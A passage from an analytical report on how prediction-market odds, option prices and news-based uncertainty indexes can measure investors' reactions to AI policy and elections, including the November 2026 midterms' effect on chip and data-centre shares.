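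Here β is the estimate of V, α is the market's average drift, and e is everything else that moved shares. News that moves shares without moving the contract is part of e, so it adds noise to the estimate but doesn't bias it.

The 2006 Senate election shows that this method can detect small effects. Republicans began the night with a 70% chance of keeping their majority. Their chance rose above 90% on early exit polls, then fell to 10% as the last counties reported in Virginia and Missouri. Snowberg and colleagues estimate that the change of control lowered the S&P 500 by 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. An 80-point fall in the Republicans' chances would then have lowered share prices by only 0.8 × 0.2%, or 0.16%, which is too small to detect in a day's closing prices.

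Contracts also help researchers study older elections, for which only daily prices are available. A 2003 study by Santa-Clara and Valkanov in effect assumed that each party had a 50% chance in every presidential election from 1928 to 1996. It found no reliable difference in how shares reacted to the two parties, with an estimated gain of 1.3% from a Republican win and a standard error of 0.9. Snowberg and colleagues replaced the 50% with odds from historical betting markets, and the estimate rose to 3.0%, with a standard error of 1.2. The inaccurate probabilities had added noise that pulled the earlier estimate towards zero.

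The slope is a good estimate only if V stays the same while p changes. If investors also change their minds about what the event would do, the share moves by

ΔP = V·Δp + p·ΔV

where V is the old estimate of the effect, p is the new probability and ΔV is the change in the estimate. On an ordinary election night the first term is the larger one. Once everybody knows who has won, Δp is zero, and only the second term can still move prices. The distinction matters a great deal for November 2026.

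### What investors expected before the vote

Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* put the Democrats' chance of taking the Senate at 53% on 1 September. *Midterm Polymarket Odds* (Francis, 2026) reported that by 20 October it was 64.5%, with 91.5% for the House. On the eve of the election, *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds* (Chinn, 2026) put the odds of a sweep of both houses at about 3 to 1, or 75%.

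Austin (2026), in *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say*, reports that the Senate odds rose from 72.4% on Kalshi and 74% on Polymarket before the first polls closed to 98% on both by 8:40 p.m. in New York. The US stock market had closed at 4 p.m. and would not reopen until 9:30 the next morning, so investors had all night to think about the result.

The Texas governor's race was a much bigger surprise, and it mattered more for data centres. Hinojosa had trailed in the polls throughout the campaign (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). Early on election night, both exchanges still favoured Abbott, though Hinojosa's odds were climbing fast (Ramirez, 2026, *Prediction markets show a tightened race for Texas governor*). Scripps News published *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026)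 at 11:23 p.m., again long before the stock market opened.

Some of the effect of a Democratic Congress must already have been in share prices by then. The Nasdaq fell about 8% between its record on 6 October and election day while the Democrats' chances rose, but Snowberg and colleagues warn against using this kind of correlation to measure an election's effect. In the summer of 2008, Barack Obama's odds and the S&P 500 had a correlation of about −0.9, and some commentators wrote of an "Obama Slump". More likely, a weak economy was lowering share prices and hurting Obama's opponent. In 2026, too, falling shares could have hurt the president's party, or the same worries could have moved both shares and the odds.

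### Two days of trading

The table shows the first two trading days after the vote. The figures come from Gioino's *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (2026), 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026), and two Reuters reports in The Straits Times, *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) and *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

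| | Wednesday 4 November | Thursday 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −3.1% | −12.3% |
| Nvidia | −3% | −9.2% |
| AMD | +1% | −17% |
| IREN (data centres) | −11% | over −14% |
| Applied Digital (data centres) | −6.7% | over −14% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% |

A careless event study could get opposite answers from these numbers, depending on the window it used. The Senate result was a surprise of about 27 percentage points. Dividing the Nasdaq's Wednesday gain by 0.27 implies that a Democratic Senate was worth +5% to technology shares. Over both days the Nasdaq lost 4.2%, which implies −15%. Snowberg and colleagues estimated much smaller effects for the changes of Senate control in 2002 and 2006, at 0.6% and 0.2% of the S&P 500, both in favour of the Republicans.

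Wednesday's figures also reflect a fall in the oil price that had nothing to do with AI policy. Oil fell more than 8% as investors bet that the election result would hasten the end of the Iran war, and cheaper oil lifted shares in general. If those investors were right about the war, the election affected shares partly through the oil price.

The differences between companies fit an election effect much better. Democrats had made gains in Texas and Georgia, two important data-centre states where public opposition was growing, and Gioino reports that voters passed most of 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction. On Wednesday, shares in companies that build or supply data centres fell, while shares in Microsoft and Amazon, which pay for much of the construction, rose. Reuters explained that a slower build-out would reduce the demands on big technology companies' cash but hurt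 builders whose growth depends on speed. AMD's small gain can be explained by the faster growth it had just forecast.

The slope gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Vistra, a Texas-based power company that stands to gain from data centres' demand for electricity, fell 14% on Wednesday. If Hinojosa's rise from 35% to certainty caused the whole fall, her win rather than a loss lowered Vistra's value by 14/0.65, or about 22%. That probably overstates the effect of the Texas race, because the ballot measures and other governors' races were settled the same night. But Hinojosa's odds were already rising during Tuesday, and if they were above 35% by the market's close, the surprise was smaller and the implied effect is larger.

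### Does Thursday's fall fit?

Thursday's fall cannot have been a reaction to news about who controlled Congress. The Senate contract had stood at 98% since Tuesday evening, so the probability of a Democratic Senate (p in the formula above) could rise by at most two points. For that rise to explain a 5.5% fall, a Democratic Senate would have to lower the Nasdaq by 275%, which is impossible. Either investors changed their view of what the Democrats' win would do (ΔV), or other news moved the shares.

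There is some evidence that investors changed their view. Foxhall (2026) reported in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* that the governor-elect wanted a moratorium to last until the state legislature met in January. The article appeared less than twenty minutes before Wednesday's close, although Hinojosa's position may not have been new to investors. South Korea's main index then fell 5.3% overnight. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, singled out the governorships, which investors may have paid less attention to on Wednesday while celebrating a divided government.

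But Reuters linked the fall to tighter financing and doubts about the return on AI spending as well as to construction. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing power and borrow heavily, had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and Thursday's falls of 10% and 15% were only a small part of that. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of almost 12.7% of the sum insured. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026), Qualcomm had also disappointed investors with weak sales of smartphone chips, which have little to do with data-centre permits.

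The share price moves of Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest to explain by the election alone. Both shares rose on Wednesday and fell on Thursday. If investors had only become more convinced on Thursday that construction would slow, both should have risen again, for the same reason as on Wednesday. A general loss of confidence in AI spending explains the fall more easily, though investors may also have begun to fear that a slowdown would leave cloud companies short of capacity.

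If chip shares move 1.5 times as much as the S&P 500, the market model gives the chip index an abnormal return of −5.5% on Wednesday and −5.7% on Thursday. If they move twice as much, the figures are −6.3% and −3.5%. By this measure, chip shares surprisingly reacted about as strongly on Wednesday, the quiet day, as on Thursday, or more strongly. But the Thursday figures understate the reaction, because AI shares also pulled down the S&P 500, which is the benchmark. Four of its eleven sectors rose that day, so without AI shares the market might have fallen little, and the true abnormal return could be close to the chip index's full return of −12%.

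Wednesday's split between builders and buyers is therefore better evidence of what investors believed about the election than Thursday's fall. The fall probably reflected both second thoughts about data-centre policy and worries about financing, and we can't tell from closing prices how much each contributed. *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) similarly notes that market coverage did not establish the election as the only cause. A longer window would not help, because it would include more unrelated news. A better test would compare companies building in Texas and Ohio with similar companies building in states where the politics had not changed. If permits were the main worry, the companies building in Texas and Ohio should have lost more on Thursday.

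### Contracts on AI policy and AI models

Investors in data centres care about what election winners will do, but election contracts only cover who will hold office. Contracts can also cover government decisions directly. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a plan by DARPA, the American defence research agency, for a market on questions such as whether US forces would leave a certain country within two years. Such contracts are hard to write, because the exchange pays out according to their wording and a policy rarely happens all at once.

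How a contract settles can depend on its exact wording. For example, a hypothetical contract on whether the US would "allow H200 sales to China" by the end of 2025 could settle as yes or no, depending on its exact terms. Trump announced permission that December, but the formal easing came only in January 2026 and the first deliveries in August. Under either reading, a price of 80 cents would reveal little about Nvidia's future revenue, since Nvidia also had permission to sell the H20 and sold hardly any. Contracts on AI laws have the same weakness. California's legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it, so a contract on passage would have paid out for a bill that never became law.

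Wording also limits how much we can learn from contracts on which company has the best AI model. Polymarket has settled such contracts by the ranking on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for one. The votes produce Elo ratings, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a user has a 51.4% chance of preferring a model rated 10 points above the other. The contract would pay in full on that lead, which most users would not notice. Its price is therefore a forecast of which company will rank first on a certain date, and it can jump from 30 to 90 cents without anyone changing their view of AI's economic importance.

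Release dates are easier to define, and contracts on them have already helped in research on AI. Björkegren studied how bond yields move around model releases and needed to know whether investors learn of a release early. One piece of evidence was a Polymarket contract on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise on Sunday, 3 August 2025, four days before the release. American stock exchanges were closed that day, so the contract's price moved before share prices there could. The rise could have come from public hints or inside knowledge, and the price alone doesn't show which. Either way, an event window that opened on the day of the release would have missed part of the reaction.

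The contract could show only that the release date had leaked. Björkegren adds that information about how much better GPT-5 would be had been coming out for months. A trader could have been certain that the model would appear on Thursday without knowing whether it would be a breakthrough or a disappointment, and Nvidia's shareholders had far more reason to care about the model's quality than its release day. Dividing the change in a share's price by the change in the release-date odds would therefore estimate the value of getting GPT-5 that week instead of later. To estimate the value of a better model, a researcher would need a contract on its performance, such as its score on a named test by a certain date.

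## What option prices add about size and timing

Exchanges already list options that let traders bet on how far Nvidia's shares will move by a given Friday. Researchers can use the prices of these options to estimate how large a move investors were prepared for and when they thought it might come. The prices contain much less information about the direction of the move or its cause.

### From an option's price to a volatility

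A put option gives the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, while a call gives the right to buy at one. Both expire on a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 and an investor buys a one-month call and a one-month put, both with a strike of $100. If the share ends the month at $115, the call is worth $15 and the put nothing. If it ends at $85, the put is worth $15. This pair, known as a straddle, pays out after a large move in either direction, so it costs more when traders expect larger moves.

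Implied volatility puts option prices on a common scale. It is the yearly standard deviation of returns at which the standard pricing formula, Black–Scholes, gives the option's market price. In the example, the call and the put would cost about $4.60 each at an implied volatility of 40%, and about $5.75 each at 50%. A year has 252 trading days, so dividing 40% by the square root of 252 gives a daily standard deviation of about 2.5%.

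### Isolating one date

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If each day's move is independent of the others, daily variances add up, so an event on a known date can be separated from ordinary trading:

total variance to expiry = ordinary daily variance × number of days + event variance

Suppose an option has 21 trading days left and an implied volatility of 50%, while the share's ordinary volatility is 40%. The total variance is 0.50² × 21/252 = 0.0208, and ordinary trading accounts for 0.40² × 21/252 = 0.0133. The remaining 0.0075 is the event's variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.7%. Adding that day's ordinary variance gives a standard deviation of about 9% for the whole event day, compared with 2.5% for a normal day.

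The ordinary level of volatility can be estimated from an option that expires just before the event. According to CME Group, on 25 September 2024 implied volatility on S&P 500 futures was 11.92% for options expiring on 4 November, the day before the US presidential election, and 14.32% for those expiring on 7 November. By the calculation above, the event in the three extra days had a standard deviation of about 2.8%. Part of that may reflect the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision, which was also announced on 7 November. The S&P 500 rose 2.5% the day after the vote.

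A researcher can also use two options that both expire after the event. If one covers a single week and the other covers two, doubling the total variance implied by the first and subtracting the total implied by the second leaves only the event's variance. In *Option Pricing of Earnings Announcement Risks*, Dubinsky, Johannes and colleagues (2019) used option prices to separate earnings news from ordinary volatility. They found that the uncertainty investors anticipated was large, varied over time and helped predict how volatile the shares would be.

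These option prices don't show whether investors expect the share to rise or fall, because a straddle pays the same for a 9% move in either direction. Investors who expect good news also buy the share before the announcement, which raises its price until the good and bad surprises roughly balance.

### What different strikes reveal

Comparing the prices of options with different strikes gives a distribution of outcomes. Suppose puts with strikes of $89, $90 and $91 cost $1.00, $1.22 and $1.47. Buying the $89 and $91 puts and selling two of the $90 puts costs 3 cents. If the share can end only at whole-dollar prices, this combination pays $1 at $90 and nothing at any other price. The implied chance of ending at $90 is therefore about 3%, ignoring interest. Repeating the calculation at every strike gives the risk-neutral distribution.

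Alexiou, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Pricing Event Risk*, found that the distribution of stock prices implied by options often has two humps before earnings announcements. A standard deviation alone, such as 9%, would not show whether investors expect one of two clear outcomes, such as a ban or no ban, or a wide range of possible profits.

The tails of the distribution usually overstate the chance of outcomes that investors fear, because option prices include the insurance premium described in the first section. If an extra dollar were worth twice as much to investors in a market crash as otherwise, a crash that they give a 2% chance would appear to have a 3.9% chance. The tails understate the chance of outcomes that would make investors richer.

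Lazarus, Stanton and Walden (2026), in *Implied Event Risk from Option Prices*, extend the two-expiry method from variances to whole distributions. They test it on Elon Musk's bid for Twitter and the antitrust case over AT&T's purchase of Time Warner. They interpret the results directly as investors' beliefs because such events hardly affect the economy as a whole. That interpretation is much harder to justify for Nvidia, which is a large part of the stock market and whose worst days often coincide with losses on other AI shares.

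### The price of political uncertainty

The main study of options around political events is *The Price of Political Uncertainty* (2016), by Kelly, Pástor and Veronesi. They used stock index options from 20 countries around national elections and international summits. For each event, they compared options expiring soon after it with options on the same index expiring about a month earlier and a month later. Averaging the earlier and later options removes any steady trend in volatility from the comparison.

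Options whose lives spanned a political event were about 5% more expensive on average, and the difference was larger when the economy was weak. To study extreme risks, the researchers measured how much more expensive puts become as their strikes move further below the current price. They also compared implied variance with the variance that followed, because high option prices may simply reflect accurate forecasts of large moves.

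The study shows that investors pay for protection against political uncertainty. It doesn't show that they expected bad policies, since an election with one very good and one mildly bad possible outcome also makes options expensive. The results are averages over many events, so they don't show whether option prices before any single election were too high.

### The November 2026 elections

Futures on the VIX, an index of the S&P 500's implied volatility over the next 30 days, allow the same comparison for the American elections of November 2026. The quotes come from 金融界's *VIX期货提前拉响警报！美国11月中期选举料成美股高波动窗口*, published on 26 August 2026. The dates follow from the standard expiry calendar.

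| VIX future | Quote | Period covered | Includes the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 17.4 | 16 September to 16 October | No |
| October | 19.0 | 21 October to 20 November | Yes |
| November | 19.7 | 18 November to 18 December | No |

The October future was 0.45 points above the average of its neighbours. In variance terms, that difference is equivalent to one extra event with a standard deviation of about 1.2%, less than half the figure for 2024. The estimate is rough, because an error of half a point in the quotes could account for the whole difference.

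This small gap may explain why professionals disagreed about the same curve. In August a portfolio manager quoted by 金融界 saw an election bump. In September Kitco (2026) quoted Michael Purves of Tallbacken Capital Advisors, who saw no premium for the midterms. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported signs of extra demand for protection in early November. The VIX futures curve usually slopes upwards when volatility is low, so a higher price for November than for September is not evidence of an election premium.

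Daily options gave a more precise estimate. In late August they implied a move of about 1.4% in the S&P 500 on 4 November, the day after the vote. The index rose 1.6% that day. Thursday's much larger fall came after these options expired, so their prices contained no information about it.

The 1.4% covers every kind of news. 金融界 mentions the backlash against data centres as a reason for concern, and reports that Bank of America strategists warned of a fall of more than 10% the following year if Democrats won the Senate and the Texas governorship. But Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Midterm Elections?*, expected a possible return to war with Iran to matter more than the vote, and index options cannot separate the effects of the two.

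In *Markets Whipsawed on the Election Results*, Spivak (2026) attributed Wednesday's rebound from an overnight sell-off to relief that the event had passed. Option prices can help check whether relief could be that large. If investors earn an extra 5% a year for holding shares with a yearly volatility of 16%, then at the same reward per unit of variance they would demand only about 0.03% for an event with a standard deviation of 1.2%. Relief could explain much more only if investors had feared a rare disaster that this calculation misses.

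A better test of beliefs about AI policy would use options on individual companies. Nvidia options expiring on 30 October and 6 November fall on either side of the vote, and both expire before its earnings report on 17 November. If investors expected the results to matter especially for AI, the election move implied by these options should have been much larger than Nvidia's usual sensitivity to the S&P 500 would predict. Power companies and data-centre builders in Texas would be an even better comparison.

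### Earnings dates get in the way

The prices of options with later expiry dates would also have reflected the expected reaction to Nvidia's earnings, which can easily hide the effect of a policy event. The News International's *Nvidia shares face $280B swing after earnings, Options show* (2026) reported in August that options implied a 5.4% move after the company's next results. The shares then rose 8.74%. 金融界's *期权交易员预计英伟达财报后市值波动约3350亿美元* (2026) reported that the implied move before the November results was 8.5%, or about $335 billion in market value, more than twice the average move after the previous eight reports. The shares then fell 2.9%.

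These two misses are consistent with well-priced options. Traders usually take such figures from the price of a straddle, which corresponds to the average size of the move, about 0.8 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a move at least as large as August's had roughly a one in five chance, as did a move no larger than November's.

The November figure is also hard to attribute to earnings alone. The earnings report was Nvidia's first since Jensen Huang resigned (Phillips 2026, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*), and the government had restricted remote access to American chips the day before. Traders who bought protection for that night may have been worried about profits, the company's leadership or China.

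### Rules without a date

Governments impose most export controls without announcing a date in advance, so option prices can rarely isolate the risk of one. If investors had feared the H20 ban for months before April 2025, they would have paid slightly more for options at every expiry, and that increase would have looked the same as one caused by worry about tariffs or demand.

The AI Diffusion rule is more promising because companies had to comply by 15 May 2025. No option study of the rule or of the H20 ban seems to exist, but the data would allow one. Nvidia's share price alone could not show whether investors thought the rule was harmless or thought it was harmful but unlikely to last. Options can help because these beliefs imply different amounts of uncertainty. If the rule would cut Nvidia's value by V and has a chance q of surviving, the standard deviation of the final decision's effect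 is

V·√(q(1 − q))

The scenario in each row of the table would cause the same 2% fall on publication if the rule came as a complete surprise. The last column assumes that Nvidia's ordinary daily moves have a standard deviation of 3% and that investors learn the outcome in the week of the deadline.

| Loss if the rule stays (V) | Chance that it survives (q) | Standard deviation of the decision | Implied volatility for the deadline week |
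|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 47.6% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 4% | 55.4% |

Subtracting the variance to 9 May from the variance to 16 May would isolate that week, and the week to 23 May could serve as a comparison. All three dates came before Nvidia's earnings report in late May. The eight-point gap between the first and last rows might be visible, but that spring's tariff turmoil could easily hide the two-point gap between the first and second.

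The bigger weakness is that the news may not arrive on the compliance date. News of the plan to scrap the rule came out about a week before the deadline. If investors expected the decision to leak at some unknown time, the extra variance would have been spread across options expiring in several different weeks.

### DeepSeek and the shock nobody dated

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek caused a much larger shock in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a 17% one-day fall in Nvidia's shares. Schaeffer's (2025) put Nvidia's implied volatility at 38% as the sell-off began, near the bottom of its range for the previous year. It jumped from 42% to 67% that day on a different measure, reported in OptionStrat's *DeepSeek and Reality (And Not the Artificial Kind)*.

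The low starting level of implied volatility shows that investors were not expecting a large move soon, though they may still have thought such a shock possible. A perceived 1% chance of a 17% fall within a month would have raised one-month implied volatility by only about half a point, and a 5% chance by only about two points. The prices of puts with very low strikes would be better evidence of such beliefs, although they also contain the largest insurance premium.

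The jump to 67% suggests that investors expected further large moves. Comparing options with different expiry dates would show how long they expected the turbulence to last. *Compiling and forecasting implied volatility surfaces via survey sampling* (2026) finds that Nvidia's implied volatility typically jumps around earnings and tariff announcements and falls back within days.

### Fear, AI exposure and the price of puts

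*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looks for AI risk across many non-technology firms around the release of ChatGPT, instead of around one policy date. It uses environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well each firm manages problems such as data breaches. If ChatGPT made investors worry about accidents with AI, options that protect against large losses in poorly rated firms' shares should have become more expensive.

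Option prices give only weak evidence of a relation between firms' ratings and the relative price of low-strike puts. The t-statistic was −1.83, just short of the usual threshold, and the effect was not significantly stronger for firms more exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that the option sample was too small and noisy, or that investors had become more worried about badly managed firms in general. If investors had become more worried, other news in those weeks could have produced the same pattern. A second measure, the skewness of returns, gave a significant result, but they describe it in one place as coming from option prices and in another from daily share returns.

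Shen used option prices to estimate expected returns on S&P 500 companies. The estimates were 0.45% to 0.73% a month higher for the companies that discussed AI most than for those that discussed it least, which Shen interprets as compensation for regulatory uncertainty. But the method calculates a share's expected return from its option-implied variance, whatever the cause of that variance. A company with an implied volatility of 46% has an estimated return about 5.5 percentage points a year higher than one at 32%. AI companies could be more volatile because of competition or uncertain demand, so the result is poor evidence about regulation.

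Expensive puts may also have become a less reliable sign that informed investors fear a fall. Li and Wang (2026), in *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk*, analysed 12.36 million daily observations of American companies from 2015 to 2026. They measured the "smirk", the implied volatility of low-strike puts minus that of calls with strikes near the share price. A large smirk predicted lower returns over the next month in 2015–2019, but in 2023–2026 the relation was only about a quarter as strong and no longer statistically significant. Over three months, the relation had reversed, so that a larger smirk was associated with higher returns.

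In a machine-learning model for 2023–2026, which Li and Wang call the "AI/mega-cap" period, the most useful predictor was instead the implied volatility of calls with high strike prices. They suggest that small investors' demand for options has distorted prices, though they have no data on who traded. Their sample includes all kinds of companies, so the change may have little to do with AI. Option prices still contained some information about crashes. Given one company about to crash and one that was not, their best model ranked the first as riskier 67% of the time, compared with 71% in 2015–2019.

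### Options on a very rich future

The prices of options lasting several years could in principle show how likely investors think an enormous AI boom is. The forum post *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, by a user called Sapphire, argued that calls on the S&P 500 were a cheap bet on rapid AI progress. With the index at about 6,100, a call expiring in December 2028 with a strike of 12,000 cost roughly $20 and would pay 100 times that if the index reached 14,000. One commenter calculated that the price implied a 1.81% chance that the call would pay anything, while the index had doubled in 4.3% of past four-year periods.

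A rough check using the prices in the post suggests that the commenter's figure is reasonable. Each rise of 1,000 in the strike halved the price, so the 11,000 call cost about $40. Buying that call and selling the 12,000 call cost $20 and paid at most $1,000, which implies a chance of about 2%. The same trade with both strikes 1,000 higher implies about 1%.

However, 1.81% is a risk-neutral probability, and investors would be much richer if the index doubled. If an extra dollar would then be worth half as much to them, the price is consistent with a belief that the chance of doubling was about 3.6%, close to the historical frequency. The calls may therefore have been less of a bargain than they looked, and their price doesn't show that investors were ignoring AI.

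This figure is also not the probability of transformative AI, because the index could double through inflation or an ordinary boom, and AI could transform the economy without making listed companies much more valuable. Some commenters doubted that investors would keep their gains after such a change. A trader who thought transformative AI likely, but expected money to matter less afterwards, would have little reason to buy the calls and push up their price.

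## News-based measures of uncertainty about AI and its regulation

Option prices reflect only what might happen before the options expire. Indexes that count newspaper articles can also capture worries with no set date, such as what AI will do to wages or whether Congress will regulate it, but the counts may reflect journalists' concerns more than investors'.

### Building a policy uncertainty index

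Most of these indexes copy the one that Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built for the United States. They searched ten large newspapers from 1985 onwards for articles with at least one word from each of three sets:

- Economy: "economic" or "economy"
- Uncertainty: "uncertain" or "uncertainty"
- Policy: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House"

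They divided each newspaper's monthly count of matching articles by the number of articles it published, and then by the standard deviation of that share between 1985 and 2009. They then averaged the ten papers' scores for each month and rescaled the result so that its 1985–2009 average was 100. For example, if 20 of a paper's 5,000 articles match in one month, its share is 0.4%. If the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, the paper scores 4. If the ten papers average 4 that month and averaged 2.5 between 1985 and 2009, the index is 160.

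To choose the policy words, teams of students read 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012 and judged whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The economists then tried about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate words and kept the one that made the fewest errors. In quarterly data from 1985 to 2012, the resulting index has a correlation of 0.86 with one based on the students' judgements, partly because the economists multiplied both series by the same count of articles about the economy and uncertainty. The students also read only articles that already contained economy and uncertainty words, so the audit mainly tested the policy words.

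The index has a correlation of 0.58 with the VIX. When Baker and colleagues replaced the policy words with stock-market words, the correlation rose to 0.73. Article counts can therefore capture a kind of uncertainty that also appears in prices.

### When coverage is mistaken for uncertainty

Two invented headlines show how the count can go wrong, if we treat each headline as a whole article:

- "Congress passes AI law, ending years of uncertainty for the digital economy"
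- "Chipmakers freeze hiring because nobody knows what Washington will ban next"

The first contains a word from every set, so it raises the index even though it reports that uncertainty has fallen. The second describes what the index should measure but contains none of the words. If every newspaper covers the new law, the index jumps in the month companies learn the rules.

Requiring a word for uncertainty does filter out some heavily covered events. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index showed no large spike. Stories like the first headline are also rare, as only 5% of the articles that the students classed as being about policy uncertainty mainly discussed a fall in it. But this means the index usually falls because journalists have stopped writing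 about the subject, which can happen long before the uncertainty is gone.

In *Policy News and Stock Market Volatility*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2019) tried 2,048 combinations of words and kept the one that best matched the VIX. The resulting newspaper index has a correlation of about 0.8 with the VIX, and it continued to match it closely after they fixed the word list in 2018. After big shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis, though, the index fell faster than the VIX, with newspaper coverage already declining while investors still expected large price swings.

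Language models can correct some of the errors of keyword matching. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained several models on the students' judgements. The best model caught 82% of the articles that the students classed as about policy uncertainty, while the keywords caught 45%. On articles from 2006 to 2012, which the models had not seen in training, monthly indexes built with the models had an average correlation of 0.76 with the human judgements, compared with 0.24 for the keywords.

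A better classifier does not fully solve the problem of attention. Hartley warns that an index that sums the model's probabilities can rise sharply if the average probability per article increases from 2% to 4% during a period of heavy coverage. Counting only articles with probabilities above a cut-off reduces this risk but misses more relevant articles. The training articles end in 2012, so an index of AI policy would need new human judgements, preferably including whether each article describes uncertainty as rising or falling.

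### The AI Uncertainty Index

Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, applied the same scaling method to AI. The search started with 34,187 articles that the news database Factiva had tagged as being about AI. It was then limited to twenty outlets: ten American, seven British and three from the euro area. An article had to contain a word from each of these sets:

| Set | Examples |
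|---|---|
| AI | "machine learning", "ChatGPT", "Nvidia", "Amazon", "Apple" |
| Economy | "econom-", "growth", "job", "productivity", "wage" |
| Uncertainty | "uncert-", "risk", "unknown", "volat-" |

None of the sets contains a word for policy, so an article about the risk that chatbots will replace accountants counts even if it never mentions a government. ESCoE's *AI Uncertainty Index*, the index's page at a British centre for economic statistics, describes the index as a measure of uncertainty about AI's economic effects, of which uncertainty about AI policy is only one part.

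The index rose most around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The articles behind even a single peak cover several subjects. Those about R1, for example, discussed lost jobs, competition for American technology companies, and export controls.

Between January 2016 and April 2025, the index had a correlation of 0.2 with Baker and colleagues' policy index and −0.1 with the VIX. It barely changed during the pandemic in 2020, when the older measures rose sharply, and it rose after ChatGPT's release, while they remained fairly stable. Reyes concludes that it captures a separate kind of uncertainty. That is possible, since the VIX covers only the next 30 days and many questions about AI will take years to answer. But a count of articles about any new subject could also have a low correlation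 with the VIX. Reyes read 120 articles to check that the software had separated and labelled them correctly, which is a much narrower test than asking readers whether the articles expressed uncertainty.

Reyes also built a second index without the requirement for an uncertainty word, so it counts all articles about AI and the economy. This count explains 99% of the variation in the AI Uncertainty Index, because nearly all long articles about AI and jobs contain the word "risk". The AI Uncertainty Index is therefore almost entirely a measure of how much newspapers write about AI and the economy. People may well be more uncertain about AI when newspapers write more about it, but the index can't show that.

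### Separating worry from good news

Reyes wanted to measure how AI uncertainty affects the American economy, but heavy coverage of AI can include good news as well as worry. The study therefore used the remaining 1%, which reflects how much more or less talk of uncertainty each month had than the amount of AI coverage would predict.

The estimates come from a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables and treats the unpredicted part as shocks. Reyes used the remaining 1% to identify which shocks came from AI uncertainty. *Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026), an August update, uses only months that also contained a dated AI event, such as a model release or a new regulation. The table shows the effects of a typical shock (one standard deviation) under each approach.

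| Months used to identify the shock | S&P 500, first effect | Hours worked, first effect | Wages | Share of S&P 500 forecast errors explained after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of the raw index | +0.6% | Under −0.1% | About zero | 2.2% |
| Unusual talk of uncertainty | −1.1% | Nearly −0.2% | −0.1%, later nearly −0.2% | 7.0% |
| Unusual talk of uncertainty plus a dated event | −0.3% | Nearly −0.2% | About −0.1%, lasting | 2.2% |

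The change of sign between the first two rows supports the idea that the raw index mixes worry with good news. However, the share-price estimates are fragile. Requiring a dated event reduced the estimated fall from 1.1% to 0.3%.

The second row is also less precise than it looks. In this method, a variable's first effect depends on how closely its unpredicted movements follow the unusual talk of uncertainty. The t-statistic for that link exceeds the usual threshold of about 2 in absolute value only for hours worked, at −2.23. It is well short for share prices, at −1.38, and wages, at −0.29. Reyes presents the weak links as a sign that the measure isn't picking up other shocks, but they also mean the data can't rule out a first effect of zero on share prices or wages.

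The later fall in wages comes from how the model projects the shock's effects over time. Reyes suggests that workers bargain less hard when they don't know which skills will keep their value. That is plausible, but the study has only 112 months of data, most from before ChatGPT, so a few unusual months could strongly affect the results.

### A risk premium is not an event return

Other researchers ask whether investors demand a risk premium, meaning a higher average return, for holding shares exposed to AI risk. This premium accumulates over years, while an event return, such as Nvidia's fall after the H20 ban, happens when news changes what investors expect.

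The two can have opposite signs even when they result from the same belief. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a strict AI law that would cut a company's share price by 20%. Investors would accept an average return of 5% a year from a similar company without this risk, but they want 7% from this one. The share then has to return 10% in years without the law, because

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 20% = 7%

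The share earns a risk premium of 2 percentage points a year and returns −20% at the event. A researcher who sees only the high average return might think that investors like regulation, while one who sees only the fall might think the share is a bad investment, even though investors were paid in advance for taking the risk.

A short sample can also mislead. If no strict law arrives in ten years, the share in the example returns 10% a year and its premium appears to be 5 points instead of 2. Ordinary noise is an even bigger problem. For a long-short portfolio whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, distinguishing a premium of 2 points from zero with the usual confidence would take about a hundred years of data.

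### Opportunity and regulation in earnings calls

Shen tried to measure such premiums using what companies discuss on earnings calls. The measure is the share of a call's words and two-word phrases that appear in a list of AI terms taken from the titles of 159,444 academic papers. Narrower versions count an AI term only if its sentence also contains a phrase about opportunity, regulation or risk.

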